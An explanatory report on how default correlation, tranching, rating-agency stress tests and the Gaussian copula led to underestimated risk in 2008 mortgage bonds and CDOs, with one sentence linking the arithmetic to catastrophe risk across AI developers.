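# Default correlation in the 2008 mortgage securities collapse and its lesson for estimating AI risk

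## Mortgage pools, tranches and credit ratings

Default correlation measures how much different borrowers, or different bonds, tend to default together. A lender whose loans have low default correlation can expect fairly steady losses, while one whose loans have high correlation can expect long periods with few losses and then years in which a large part of the loans fail at once. In the early 2000s American banks turned risky home loans into bonds with the highest credit rating. These bonds were considered safe because people believed the loans behind them would not fail together. House prices then fell across the United States, and many of the bonds failed together. MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, cites an October 2008 estimate by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that put the losses of the crisis at $1.4 trillion, including $770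 billion in securities built from mortgages and other pooled debts.

The same arithmetic applies outside finance to any sum of separate risks that may share a cause, such as the chance of a catastrophe across several companies that develop advanced AI.

### From a borrower's default to a mortgage bond

A bank places a large collection of home loans, called a pool, in a separate legal entity such as a trust. The trust pays for the loans by selling securities, and the buyers receive the borrowers' payments. In the simplest version, every buyer has an equal share of the payments and the losses. Bankers more often divided the claims into ranked tranches. Losses fall on the most junior tranche until nothing is left of it, then on the next one up, and reach the senior tranche last. In this report, a mortgage bond is a tranche of a security backed directly by a pool of home loans.

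*Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) analyzes a 2006 deal called GSAMP Trust 2006-NC2. The deal held $881.5 million of subprime loans (loans to people with poor credit histories) from the lender New Century Financial. The table groups the deal's tranches from the bottom up and shows their ratings from the agency Standard & Poor's (S&P), whose safest grade is AAA.

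| Tranches | Share of the pool | Losses begin once the pool has lost | S&P rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.40% | 0% | none |
| B-2 and B-1 | 1.70% | 1.40% | BB to BB+ |
| M-9 to M-7 | 3.45% | 3.10% | BBB- to BBB+ |
| M-6 to M-4 | 4.90% | 6.55% | A- to A+ |
| M-3 to M-1 | 9.20% | 11.45% | AA- to AA+ |
| A (five classes) | 79.35% | 20.65% | AAA |

When a borrower in this pool stops paying and the house goes to a forced sale, the sale recovers part of the debt. On the first 44 loans that ended in a loss, the trust lost 43.6 cents per dollar owed, or about $50,000 a loan.

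Borrowers in the pool paid an average of 8.30% a year in interest, while interest to the bondholders, servicing fees and an interest-rate hedge together cost 6.19%. The remaining 2.11%, the "excess spread", covers losses before any tranche shrinks. Dealers estimated that, with this protection, a typical pool would have to lose 9% before its BBB- bonds lost any principal, about twice the loss that the tranches below them could absorb alone. But excess spread protects only against losses that arrive gradually, because whatever is left after covering each month's losses goes to the owners of tranche X and cannot cover later ones. Those owners had collected $16.1 million by August 2007.

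Losses that exceed the excess spread fall first on tranche X, which exists because the trust holds slightly more in loans than it has issued in bonds. They fall next on the B tranches, and then on the M tranches, which are the middle, or mezzanine, tranches. The M tranches are thin. Owners of M-8, which is rated BBB, begin to lose money when the pool's losses pass 3.90%, and have lost everything by 5.15%. Owners of the A tranches lose nothing until the pool's losses pass 20.65%.

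Different kinds of investor held each tranche. In early deals the bank that arranged the security usually kept the bottom tranche; later, hedge funds sometimes bought it for its high interest rate. The mezzanine tranche was harder to sell, and its buyers tended to be specialists. MacKenzie, who interviewed market participants, found that these buyers often asked for the records of the individual loans, ran their own default models and could insist on changes to the pool. The AAA tranches, which one interviewee described as easy to sell "to people who don't want to think", went to institutions such as banks, insurers and pension funds.

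### From a mortgage bond to a mortgage CDO

Banks got around the shortage of mezzanine buyers by using collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a set of tranches issued against a pool of bonds or loans, and a mortgage CDO's pool consists mainly of mortgage bonds. Its manager bought BBB and similar bonds from many separate deals, pooled them, and sold new tranches against the pool. A Credit Suisse banker told a conference, "So we created the investor," according to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), the official US inquiry into the crisis. Eventually CDOs were buying virtually all the BBB mortgage bonds on offer, and the specialists who used to inspect the loans had largely left the market.

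In *Structured Finance* (2008), IMF staff estimated how a typical CDO of this kind was divided. From the bottom up, 4% was unrated, 6% was rated BBB, 6% A and 8% AA. The remaining 76% was rated AAA, with a junior layer of 14% and a senior layer of 62%, even though the bonds in the pool were mostly rated BBB.

When a dollar of loss reaches a bond like M-8, the CDO that owns the bond collects a dollar less, and the CDO's unrated tranche takes the loss. Hedge funds often held that tranche. The next losses fall on the BBB, A and AA tranches. Other CDOs had bought most of these, so a loss may pass through another set of tranches before it reaches an investor that is not a CDO. The FCIC traced one such chain through Kleros Real Estate Funding III, a CDO underwritten by the Swiss bank UBS. Kleros III bought part of an A-rated tranche of a Citigroup mortgage security, along with junior tranches of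 many others. At least half of Kleros III's own tranches below AAA then went into other CDOs. The banks that arranged CDOs, including Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, often kept the safest tranches themselves. The insurer AIG sold contracts that promised to cover any losses on CDO tranches.

An AAA investor in the IMF's typical CDO loses money only after losses use up the 24% of the pool that lies below. Each mortgage bond in the pool covers only a thin slice of the losses on its mortgages, so a bond that takes any loss is likely to lose much of its value. Losses would therefore reach the AAA investor roughly when a quarter of the bonds were wiped out over the same few years. That is close to impossible if the bonds fail independently, but the 24% offers little protection if the same event can wipe out most of them. The banks argued, and the rating agencies agreed, that when one bond failed,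 a second was very unlikely to fail at the same time.

### What a rating measures and why AAA mattered

A credit rating is an agency's opinion, expressed as a letter grade, of how likely investors are to get their money back. Of the three large agencies, S&P and Fitch rated the probability of default, while Moody's rated expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the share of their money that investors lose in a default. The difference matters for thin tranches. A company bond and a thin tranche that each have a 4% chance of default look identical on default probability alone. But if the bond repays half after a default and the tranche repays nothing, the bond's expected loss is 2% and the tranche's is 4%.

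*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reproduces the default rates that Fitch drew from the history of corporate bonds and used in its CDO model. Over ten years, 0.19% of AAA bonds defaulted, compared with 3.74% of BBB bonds and 7.26% of BBB- bonds, the lowest investment grade. The annual default rates for the ten investment grades range from 0.02% to 0.75%, so an analyst must know a security's annual default risk to a fraction of a percentage point to assign it the right grade.

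Buyers wanted AAA securities partly because of rules. MacKenzie cites a survey in which 74% of American fund managers and 78% of European ones were barred from buying anything below some minimum rating. Capital is expensive for banks, and according to Coval and colleagues, international rules let them hold half as much of it against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones. The FCIC's *The Mortgage Machine* also describes foreign investors who wanted something almost as safe as US government debt with a slightly higher return, and who found it in AAA mortgage securities.

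Ratings were also convenient, because few buyers could analyse a tranche themselves but anyone could compare the interest on two securities with the same rating. The agencies encouraged this comparison. Ashcraft and Schuermann quote a 2007 S&P document which states that an AAA corporate bond and an AAA securitized bond should have the same credit quality. But fewer than 1% of corporate issues had an AAA rating in 2007, compared with roughly 60% of structured products worldwide.

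To rate a tranche, the agencies had to know how often many defaults happen together. They had not needed to know this to rate a company's bond, because an analyst rating a bond needs an opinion about that company and can ignore whether some other company would default in the same year.

### Independence and default correlation

The probability of default, *p*, is the chance that a bond fails to pay what it owes within a stated period. Two defaults are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. If they are independent, the chance that both happen is *p* × *p*.

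Coval and colleagues explain tranches with two identical bonds, each of which has a 10% chance of defaulting and pays $1 if it survives and nothing if it defaults. The pooled bonds back two tranches of $1 each. The junior tranche pays only if both bonds survive, and the senior tranche pays unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the junior tranche with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. The senior tranche is therefore less likely to fail than either bond, even though pooling has not changed the bonds' own risk of default.

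Now suppose the two bonds always default or survive together. Both default 10% of the time, so the senior tranche also fails 10% of the time, and ranking the claims has made it no safer than a single bond.

Default correlation places a pair of bonds on the scale between these cases:

default correlation = (P(both) − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

Here P(both) is the probability that both bonds default. The top line is the amount by which joint defaults exceed what independence would produce. The bottom line is the largest value that this excess can take, which it reaches when one default always brings the other. The result is therefore 0 for independent bonds and 1 for bonds that share the same fate. With *p* at 10%, the formula rearranges to P(both) = 0.01 + 0.09 × correlation, which gives these figures:

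| Default correlation | Senior tranche fails | Junior tranche fails | Expected loss on the $2 pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 19.0% | 20 cents |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 18.1% | 20 cents |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 16.3% | 20 cents |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% | 20 cents |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 20 cents |

The last column is the same in every row because each bond loses 10 cents on average, and averages add up in the same way whether or not the bonds are related. The junior tranche fails when at least one bond defaults, which has probability 2*p* − P(both), and the senior tranche fails with probability P(both). These probabilities sum to 2*p*, so any increase in P(both) raises the senior investor's risk and lowers the junior investor's by the same amount. Someone who owned the whole pool could work out the expected loss without knowing the correlation, but would need it to work out the chance of losing the entire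 $2, which rises from 1% to 10% down the table.

Raising the default correlation from 0 to 0.1 nearly doubles the senior tranche's risk. It slightly lowers the junior tranche's risk, because the chance of at least one default falls when defaults tend to happen together.

More bonds strengthen the effect. With three independent bonds that each default 10% of the time and three tranches of $1, the senior tranche fails only if all three bonds default, which happens 0.1% of the time. The middle tranche fails 2.8% of the time and the junior tranche 27.1%. Two thirds of the money is now in securities safer than any of the bonds. If the bonds are perfectly correlated, each tranche fails 10% of the time. The tranches' failure rates add up to 30% in both cases. In Coval and colleagues' simulation of a pool of 100 bonds, higher correlation likewise raised the junior tranche's expected payoff and lowered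 the senior tranche's without changing the pool's.

For two bonds, *p* and the default correlation determine the probability of every outcome, but for three bonds they leave open how often all three default. Suppose each bond has a 10% default risk and every pair has a default correlation of zero. If the bonds are fully independent, the probability that all three default is 0.1%. But the same figures are also consistent with a case where, whenever two bonds default, the third does too, and then the probability is 1%. A modeller with a pool of hundreds of loans therefore needs a rule for how often larger groups default together, as well as the correlations between pairs. The rating agencies' standard CDO software used a formula called the Gaussian copula for this.

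## How the Gaussian copula describes defaults that move together

The Gaussian copula turns the separate default probabilities of many loans into a probability for every combination of defaults. It gives each loan a hidden number from a bell-shaped normal distribution, and these numbers tend to rise and fall together. In the simplest version, they move together because a single factor affects every loan, and one parameter sets how strongly they are correlated.

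### The one-factor model

Take a large pool of loans that each have a 5% chance of default. The hidden variable *X* of a given loan represents the borrower's financial health at the end of the period, and it has two parts:

*X* = √ρ × *M* + √(1 − ρ) × *Z*

*M* is the shared factor, such as the state of the economy, and has the same value for every loan. *Z* is specific to each borrower and covers events such as an illness or a lost job. *M* and all the *Z*s are independent standard normal variables, so each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The parameter ρ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of *X* comes from *M*.

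The square roots give *X* a variance of ρ + (1 − ρ), which is always 1, so *X* is also a standard normal variable. A modeller can therefore change ρ without changing any loan's own chance of default. Two loans share only the *M* term, so the correlation between their hidden variables is ρ. ρ is called the asset correlation because the model's first users lent to companies and took *X* to be the change in the value of a company's assets.

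A loan defaults if its *X* falls below a threshold. Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to a value. If the default probability is *p*, the threshold is Φ⁻¹(*p*), which is −1.645 when *p* is 5%.

Suppose now that the value of *M* is known. The loan defaults if √ρ × *M* + √(1 − ρ) × *Z* is less than Φ⁻¹(*p*). Moving the *M* term to the other side and dividing by √(1 − ρ) leaves a condition on *Z* alone. Since *Z* is standard normal, the probability of meeting that condition is

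default rate given *M* = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √ρ × *M*) / √(1 − ρ) )

For example, *M* falls below −2.326 in one period out of 100. With ρ at 0.3, the numerator at *M* = −2.326 is −1.645 + 0.548 × 2.326, or −0.371. Dividing by √0.7 gives −0.443, and Φ(−0.443) is 33%. A loan that defaults 5% of the time on average therefore has a 33% chance of default when the economy is this bad.

Once *M* is fixed, the only uncertainty left is in the parts private to each loan. These are independent, so the defaults are too, which is called conditional independence. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, describes the calculation as finding the probability of each loss under each economic scenario, then weighting the scenarios by how likely they are. Within a scenario, a large pool behaves like a long run of coin tosses. The share of loans that default is very close to the default rate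 given *M*, so the pool's loss depends almost entirely on *M*.

The shared factor limits how much a bank can reduce its risk by adding loans, because a larger pool averages out only the misfortunes particular to each borrower. With ρ at 0, the standard deviation of the share of loans that default is 2.2 percentage points for a pool of 100 loans and 0.2 points for a pool of 10,000. With ρ at 0.3, it is 7.1 points for 100 loans and never drops below 6.8 points, however large the pool.

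The chance of a very large loss also follows from the formula. Defaults become more common as *M* falls, so more than a share *x* of the loans default whenever *M* is below the value that produces a default rate of *x*. That happens with probability

Φ( (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(*x*)) / √ρ )

The table shows the results of both formulas for a very large pool with *p* at 5%. In the last column, *x* is 24%, the share of losses that the lower tranches absorbed in the IMF's typical mortgage CDO.

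| Asset correlation | Default correlation | Default rate in the median state (*M* = 0) | Default rate in a one-in-100 bad state (*M* = −2.33) | Chance that more than 24% default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 4.1% | 16.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 2.5% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 5.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.01% | 83.5% | 6.9% |

The average default rate over all states is 5% in every row. As the asset correlation rises, the bad states get worse and the ordinary ones get better. At a correlation of 0.3, half of all periods have a default rate below 2.5%, so a lender who looks back over a short run of ordinary years would probably underestimate *p* as well as the correlation.

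If defaulted bonds repay nothing, the last column shows the chance that an AAA tranche with 24% of the pool below it loses money. That chance is 0.1% at an asset correlation of 0.1 and 2.7% at 0.3. By Fitch's ten-year default rates, the increase takes the tranche from AAA to somewhere near BBB, even though each bond in the pool is only as likely to default as before.

### Why default correlation is the smaller number

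The table has separate columns for asset correlation, which is between the hidden variables, and default correlation, which is between the defaults themselves. At an asset correlation of 0.3, the probability that two given loans both default is 0.71%, compared with 0.25% under independence. Dividing the difference, 0.46%, by *p*(1 − *p*), which is 4.75%, gives a default correlation of about 0.10.

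Default correlation is lower than asset correlation because a default is a yes-or-no event. Two borrowers may both have a bad year, but if one ends just below the threshold and the other just above it, only the first defaults. The gap is wider for safer loans. With *p* at 1% instead of 5%, an asset correlation of 0.3 produces a default correlation of only 0.05. According to J.P. Morgan's *CreditMetrics* (1997), the technical manual for the bank's credit risk system, asset correlations of 40% to 60% typically correspond to default correlations of 2% to 4%.

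The senior tranche can thus face a large risk even when the default correlation is small. An analyst who measured a default correlation of 0.10 and entered it in the formula as the asset correlation would underestimate that risk, expecting 17% of the loans to default in the one-in-100 bad state when the correct figure is 33%.

### From Vasicek's loan pools to Li's copula

Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist, developed the model for company loans. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, reconstruct its history from documents and interviews. In 1983 Vasicek joined Diversified Corporate Loans. The firm invited banks to swap some of their own loans, which were often concentrated in one region or industry, for shares in a much larger pool, but the banks were not interested. To set the terms of a swap, Vasicek needed to know how often many companies would default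 together.

The economist Robert Merton had modeled a single company as defaulting if the value of its assets falls below what it owes. Vasicek extended this model to many companies whose asset values move together. There was almost no data on how these values moved together, and he chose the most familiar option, the multivariate normal distribution. He derived the distribution of losses on a very large pool of loans in *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution* (Vasicek, 1991), a confidential note for his next firm, KMV.

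That distribution has a long tail of heavy losses. In an example from Vasicek's later paper, a lender holds a large pool of loans, each with a 1% probability of default, and the asset correlation is 0.4. To keep its chance of failure at one in 1,000, the lender needs enough capital to cover 11 standard deviations of loss, compared with 3.1 if losses followed a normal distribution. Bank regulators later based the capital formulas in their Basel II proposals on Vasicek's distribution, according to *Dynamic Loan Losses Estimation and Implications* (2015).

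Vasicek's formula assumes that every loan has the same default probability and every pair of loans has the same correlation. He compared it with a simulation of a real bank's 479 loans, which differed widely in size and risk and depended on fourteen common factors. The formula still fitted the tail of the losses reasonably well. This supports treating a mixed pool as uniform, but it isn't evidence for the normal distribution, because the simulation also used normal variables.

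J.P. Morgan considered the uniform pool too restrictive for practical use, and its CreditMetrics system let each borrower have its own default probability. A computer drew a set of correlated normal variables, one for each borrower, counted the defaults, and repeated this many thousands of times. CreditMetrics added thresholds for changes in rating. For example, a BB company defaulted if its asset return was more than 2.30 standard deviations below average, and fell to CCC if the return was between 2.04 and 2.30 standard deviations below.

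Vasicek's model and CreditMetrics both covered a single period, usually a year, and did not show when in that period a default happened, which was a problem for contracts that made payments over several years. *On Default Correlation* (Li, 2000) solved this by modeling the time until each company defaults. Li had trained as an actuary, and actuaries had met the same problem with pensions for married couples. The death of one spouse can raise the other's risk of dying, so multiplying their separate survival probabilities gives the wrong probability that both survive. MacKenzie and Spears report that a group of actuaries had used copulas to correct for this "broken heart" effect, and that the correction reduced the value of a joint pension by about 5%.

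A copula is a function that takes the separate probabilities of several events and returns the probability that they all happen. The mathematician Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution can be split into the separate distribution of each variable and a copula that fully describes how the variables depend on one another. If the separate distributions are continuous, only one copula fits. Conversely, combining any copula with any separate distributions gives a valid joint distribution. An analyst can therefore estimate each company's default risk first and choose a copula to link the defaults later.

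Li's method of simulating default times follows this split:

1. Draw a set of correlated standard normal variables, one for each company.
2. Convert each into a probability with Φ. A draw of −1.645 becomes 5%.
3. Find the time by which the company has that probability of having defaulted.

If a company defaults at a constant rate of 10% a year, a draw of −1.645 becomes a cumulative probability of 5% and means a default after about half a year. A draw of 0 becomes 50% and means a default after 6.9 years. Because the draws are correlated, early defaults cluster.

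Li tried the method on a contract that pays $1 at the first default among five such companies within two years. The contract was worth 58 cents if the companies were independent and 16 cents if they were perfectly correlated. As with the junior tranche in the two-bond example, higher correlation reduces the chance of at least one default.

Li also proved that CreditMetrics already used a Gaussian copula. To find the chance that two companies both default within a year, CreditMetrics converts each company's default probability into a threshold, then calculates the probability that two correlated normal variables both fall below their thresholds. This calculation is, by definition, a Gaussian copula with the asset correlation as its parameter.

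Sklar's theorem guarantees that some copula fits, but it is no reason to prefer the Gaussian one, and Li pointed out that the problem has no unique solution. One alternative in his paper mixes independence with perfect dependence. Extended to a large pool with *p* at 5%, this mixture could have the loans default independently 90% of the time and either all default or all survive the other 10%. Every pair of loans then has a default correlation of 0.10, the same as in the Gaussian model with an asset correlation of 0.3. But in the one-in-100 bad state only 5% of the loans default, compared with 33% in the Gaussian model, while about once in 200 periods the entire pool defaults.

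The Gaussian copula was practical because many banks already used CreditMetrics and standard software could produce correlated normal variables. It became the usual choice at investment banks and rating agencies, despite criticism of how it treated extreme joint losses. When S&P introduced a simulation model of this type for CDOs in November 2001, a desktop computer could run 100,000 scenarios in about two and a half minutes. Investment banks had to recalculate their positions far more often, and at one bank the simulations took more than forty hours. Many banks therefore adopted the one-factor version, in which conditional independence replaces most of the simulation with a quick calculation for each value of *M*.

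### How analysts estimated the correlation

Nobody can observe the hidden variables, so analysts inferred the asset correlation from stock prices, records of past defaults and ratings, and the market prices of tranches.

CreditMetrics estimated correlations mainly from stock prices. J.P. Morgan computed correlations between industry stock indices in different countries from 190 weekly returns, then described each company as a mixture of these indices and a part specific to the company. In the manual's example, an American chemicals company takes 90% of its volatility from the US chemicals index, and a German financial company takes 80% from German insurance and banking indices. The correlation between the two companies is 0.11. For users who wanted a single correlation for a whole portfolio, the manual suggested 0.20 to 0.35, based on J.P. Morgan's own research and conversations with an economist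 at the Federal Reserve.

Stock prices are plentiful, but they don't measure default. J.P. Morgan acknowledged that its method overlooked the difference between a company's shares and its assets, and that it used weekly movements in place of quarterly or yearly ones. Frye (2008), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, adds in *Correlation and Asset Correlation in the Structural Portfolio Model* that a company whose assets are worth less than its debts may survive because its bank lends it more, while a company with ample assets may default because it runs out of cash. If such cases occur at random, companies default together less often than their asset values imply. Frye found that default data ruled out a uniform correlation above 10.8%, well below the figures in common use. For company loans, then, stock prices seem to have led analysts to overstate the correlation.

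Default records avoid this problem because they show actual defaults. If companies defaulted independently, the default rate of a large group would barely change from year to year, so the correlation can be estimated from how much the rate fluctuates. The default correlation is roughly the variance of the group's yearly default rate divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average rate. J.P. Morgan applied this to Moody's data for 1970 to 1995. Companies rated B defaulted at an average rate of 7.62% a year, with a standard deviation of 4.8 percentage points, which gives a default correlation of 3.3%. In the one-factor model, that corresponds to an asset correlation of about 0.10, close to Frye's limit.

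But 25 years provide only 25 observations. The margin of error for B companies ran from 2.0% to 6.5%, and for A companies, which rarely defaulted, from 0.15% to 4.35%. The estimate also depends on how many recessions the period included, and it does not reflect kinds of downturn that did not occur in those years.

Estimating default correlation by counting joint rating changes is limited by the same shortage of data. J.P. Morgan illustrated the approach with quarterly S&P ratings of 1,234 companies over as much as ten years. None of the roughly 790,000 pairings of a BBB company with an A company ended with both in default. The bank warned that its sample left out many of the defaults S&P had recorded, but joint defaults of highly rated companies are so rare that even a large sample may contain none. The safety of a senior tranche depends on these rare events. The approach also treats all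 companies with the same rating as identical, so two banks appear no more closely linked than a bank and an oil refiner.

A third source of estimates appeared in 2003 and 2004, when investment banks created standard tranches on fixed lists of companies, such as 125 large North American ones. Dealers traded these tranches at public prices. An analyst could run the Gaussian copula backwards from a price to find the correlation that would produce it, called the implied correlation.

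Calculating the correlation from a tranche's price sometimes gave two answers, or none. Suppose a tranche absorbs losses between 3% and 6% of a large pool, and each loan in the pool has a 2% chance of default and repays nothing if it defaults. At a correlation of 0, the pool loses exactly 2% and the tranche loses nothing. At a correlation of 1, the whole pool defaults 2% of the time, so the tranche's expected loss is 2%. At correlations in between, the expected loss can be higher, and it reaches about 12% at a correlation of 0.2. A price that reflects an expected loss of 5% fits both a low correlation and a high one, while a price that reflects 30% fits none.

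A team at J.P. Morgan got around this by recalculating the prices as if every tranche started from the first dollar of loss (0 to 3%, 0 to 6%, 0 to 9% and so on). The value of such a tranche moves in only one direction as the correlation rises, so each price matches at most one correlation, called the "base correlation". MacKenzie and Spears quote a market participant who said that the resulting model "fits the market exactly". The exact fit is weaker evidence for the model than it sounds, because the analyst picks a correlation for each tranche to match its price. Matching every tranche's price with a single asset correlation for the whole pool would be a real test of the one-factor model.

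Implied correlation also reflects what investors will pay, which depends on their appetite for risk as well as on how often they expect companies to default together. If most of them overlook a danger, the implied correlation won't reflect it either. MacKenzie found that some traders came to regard correlation as a real quantity they could buy and sell, while others suspected it was an artifact of inadequate models.

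All three methods used data on companies. Homeowners have no share price or comparable credit rating, and the standard tranches of 2003 and 2004 covered corporate debt. According to MacKenzie, the specialists who evaluated mortgage bonds did not use an explicit correlation, although those bonds would soon fill the pools of mortgage CDOs.

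## What the rating agencies assumed about mortgage defaults

The rating agencies rated a mortgage CDO in two stages, and only the second used an explicit default correlation. First, one team rated each mortgage bond by testing it against bad economic conditions, and treated the loans as independent only within those conditions. A second team then took the bonds' ratings as given and rated the CDO's tranches, using assumptions about how closely the bonds' defaults were linked. Accounts of the crisis often claim that the agencies assumed mortgages default independently, which is only partly right.

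### Stress scenarios for mortgage bonds

To earn an AAA rating from S&P, a mortgage bond had to be able to survive a repeat of the Great Depression. According to MacKenzie, S&P took default rates from the 1930s and checked that the bond's protection, mainly the tranches below it, would absorb the losses. For lower ratings, it used milder scenarios. It also assumed that each default would cost more in harsher scenarios, because a forced sale brings in less when house prices have fallen.

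The Depression rate applied to a benchmark pool of prime loans, loans to people with good credit histories. At first, analysts compared a new pool's overall features with the benchmark and required a set amount of extra protection wherever the new pool was riskier. From the mid-1990s, the agencies also used statistical models of individual loans, fitted to large sets of payment records. S&P's model, Levels, estimated a loan's risk of default from features such as its size relative to the house's value and the borrower's credit score.

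S&P used Levels to scale the scenario, not to forecast defaults. In MacKenzie's illustration, 10% of the benchmark loans default in the AAA scenario. For a pool of subprime loans with small down payments and little proof of income, the equivalent rate might be 40%, so an AAA bond backed by that pool would have to survive that many defaults.

If 40% of the loans in the GSAMP deal defaulted and each cost the trust 43.6 cents per dollar owed, the average for the deal's first losses, the pool would lose 17.4%. Excluding any excess spread, this loss would wipe out every tranche rated A+ or lower and part of the AA tranches. The AAA tranches would lose nothing, because their losses start at 20.65%.

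The test assumes conditional independence. Vasicek's model covers every value of the shared factor and weights each by its probability, while S&P fixed the factor at one very bad value. S&P could then treat the loans as independent, because the scenario had already raised the risk of all of them. The method's weakness is that it doesn't assign the scenario a probability. An AAA rating is supposed to mean a default risk of a fraction of 1% over ten years, and a single Depression is weak evidence of how often such downturns happen.

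*Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, describes how Moody's estimated a range of losses for each pool. Analysts calculated the pool's expected loss from the features of its loans and adjusted it for the quality of the lender. They then chose a standard deviation and assumed that losses followed a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of heavy losses. They used this curve to calculate the expected loss on each tranche. For a rating of Aaa, Moody's equivalent of AAA, the expected loss over five years had to be below 0.0016%, or $16 on a $1 million bond.

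This method accounts for correlation through the standard deviation instead of specifying it directly. The standard deviation would be close to zero for thousands of independent loans, so a larger figure allows for causes of default that the loans share.

In 2003 Moody's introduced Moody's Mortgage Metrics, a model that explicitly included shared causes of default. It ran every loan through 1,250 economic scenarios, each with its own path for interest rates and for unemployment and house prices in each state. On average, house prices in the simulation rose by about 4% a year. Moody's first used the model for large prime loans and for "Alt-A" loans, which fall between prime and subprime. It phased in a subprime version only in late 2006, by which time it had used the older method to rate most of the subprime bonds that later failed.

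Both agencies adjusted separately for local downturns. For a pool concentrated in one area, S&P required more protection and Moody's assumed a larger standard deviation. The big subprime lenders, which increasingly operated nationwide, avoided the penalty by spreading their pools as widely as possible across the country. This reduced the damage a regional slump could do but left all the pools exposed to the same national slump. As a result, the bonds' ratings already included most of the benefit of geographic diversification before a CDO pooled the bonds.

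### Moody's diversity score

The best support for the claim that the agencies assumed independence is the binomial expansion technique, which Moody's used for mortgage CDOs until 2005. Gary Witt, a former Moody's managing director, testified to the FCIC that the technique treats defaults as independent events (*Statement of Gary Witt*, 2010). But the calculation applied this assumption to imaginary bonds, far fewer than the real pool contained.

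The number of imaginary bonds is called the diversity score. *Moody's Approach to Rating Multisector CDOs* (Gluck and Remeza, 2000) defines it as the number of identical, independent assets whose losses mimic those of the actual pool. Moody's chose the number so that the imaginary pool had the same average default rate and the same standard deviation as the real one.

For a pool of *N* identical bonds with default probability *p* and a default correlation of ρ between every pair, the variance of the share that defaults is *p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*. For *D* independent bonds it is *p*(1 − *p*) / *D*. Setting the two equal gives

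*D* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Witt gives 0.14 as Moody's usual default correlation for two investment-grade bonds from the same sector. At that correlation, *D* is 6.7 for 100 bonds, so they count as about seven independent ones. Adding more bonds hardly helps, because *D* can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 7.1 here.

The score has a large effect on the senior tranche. Suppose each bond has a 5% chance of default and repays nothing if it defaults, and the tranches below the senior one can absorb losses of up to 30%. The rows for 10 and 20 bonds follow Witt's examples, and the other rows use the same calculation.

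| Independent bonds in the calculation | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|
| 100 | practically zero |
| 20 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 7 | 0.4% |

If an agency had assumed that 100 bonds would default independently, it would have used the first row. Moody's would have used the last row if all the bonds came from one sector.

Mortgage bonds and similar securities had hardly ever defaulted, so Moody's had too few defaults to measure correlations from. Gluck and Remeza say openly that it relied instead on discussions with its own specialists and "a considerable degree of common sense." Witt calls the results educated guesses. The assumed correlations went as high as 0.40 for some risky securities but rarely exceeded 0.15 for a pair of investment-grade bonds. Gluck and Remeza argued that Moody's had already allowed for the state of the national economy by raising the default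 rates it assumed for the bonds, so the correlations needed to cover only closer links between bonds.

Some of the guesses implied that defaults on different kinds of home loans were nearly unrelated. In Witt's reconstruction of the figures for 2004 and 2005, the default correlation between a bond backed by home equity loans and one backed by Alt-A or subprime mortgages was 0.03. A large pool split equally between the two types could therefore reach a diversity score of about 12, versus 7 for a pool of only one type, even though houses secured the loans behind both.

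Moody's also set conditions for using these correlations. As a guideline, no more than 20% of the underlying loans could come from a single state, with a higher limit for California, New York and Texas. Gluck and Remeza also warned of a "vintage effect": securities issued in the same year tend to perform alike because lenders had the same standards and faced the same competition. They recommended mixing securities from different years. But *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) found that about 75% of the assets in mortgage CDOs issued between 2005 and 2007 consisted of mortgages made in 2005 and 2006.

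The early CDOs that Moody's rated with this method held a wide mix of assets, including mortgages, credit card debt and aircraft leases. After some of the non-mortgage assets suffered heavy losses in 2001 and 2002, buyers turned to mortgages. The average diversity score of CDOs made from mezzanine bonds fell from 17 in 2003 to 14 in 2004.

The binomial method works poorly when the diversity score is low. With seven imaginary bonds, each default removes 14.3% of the pool. A senior tranche with 28% of the pool below it fails if at least two bonds default, which has a probability of 4.4%. With 29% below it, the tranche fails only if at least three default, which has a probability of 0.4%. In 2004, Witt published a "correlated binomial" model to keep the formula simple while accounting for correlation. Moody's instead turned to the Gaussian copula, which other agencies and banks were already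 adopting.

### The correlations in the copula software

S&P released its copula software, CDO Evaluator, in November 2001. Fitch followed with Vector in July 2003 and Moody's with CDOROM in May 2004, although Moody's kept the diversity score for mortgage CDOs for another year. GlobalCapital's *Standard & Poor's CDO Evaluator* lists the program's three inputs: each asset's default probability, the amount recovered after a default, and the dependence between each pair of assets. For a mortgage CDO, the default probabilities came from the ratings the mortgage team had already given the bonds.

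The table shows the asset correlations that the agencies assumed between two subprime mortgage bonds.

| Agency | Software | Asset correlation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | CDO Evaluator | 0.3 | Probably carried over from company debt |
| Moody's | CDOROM | 0.22, plus 0.1 for bonds issued in the same year | Past rating changes and judgment |
| Fitch | Vector | Up to 0.55 | Expert judgment |

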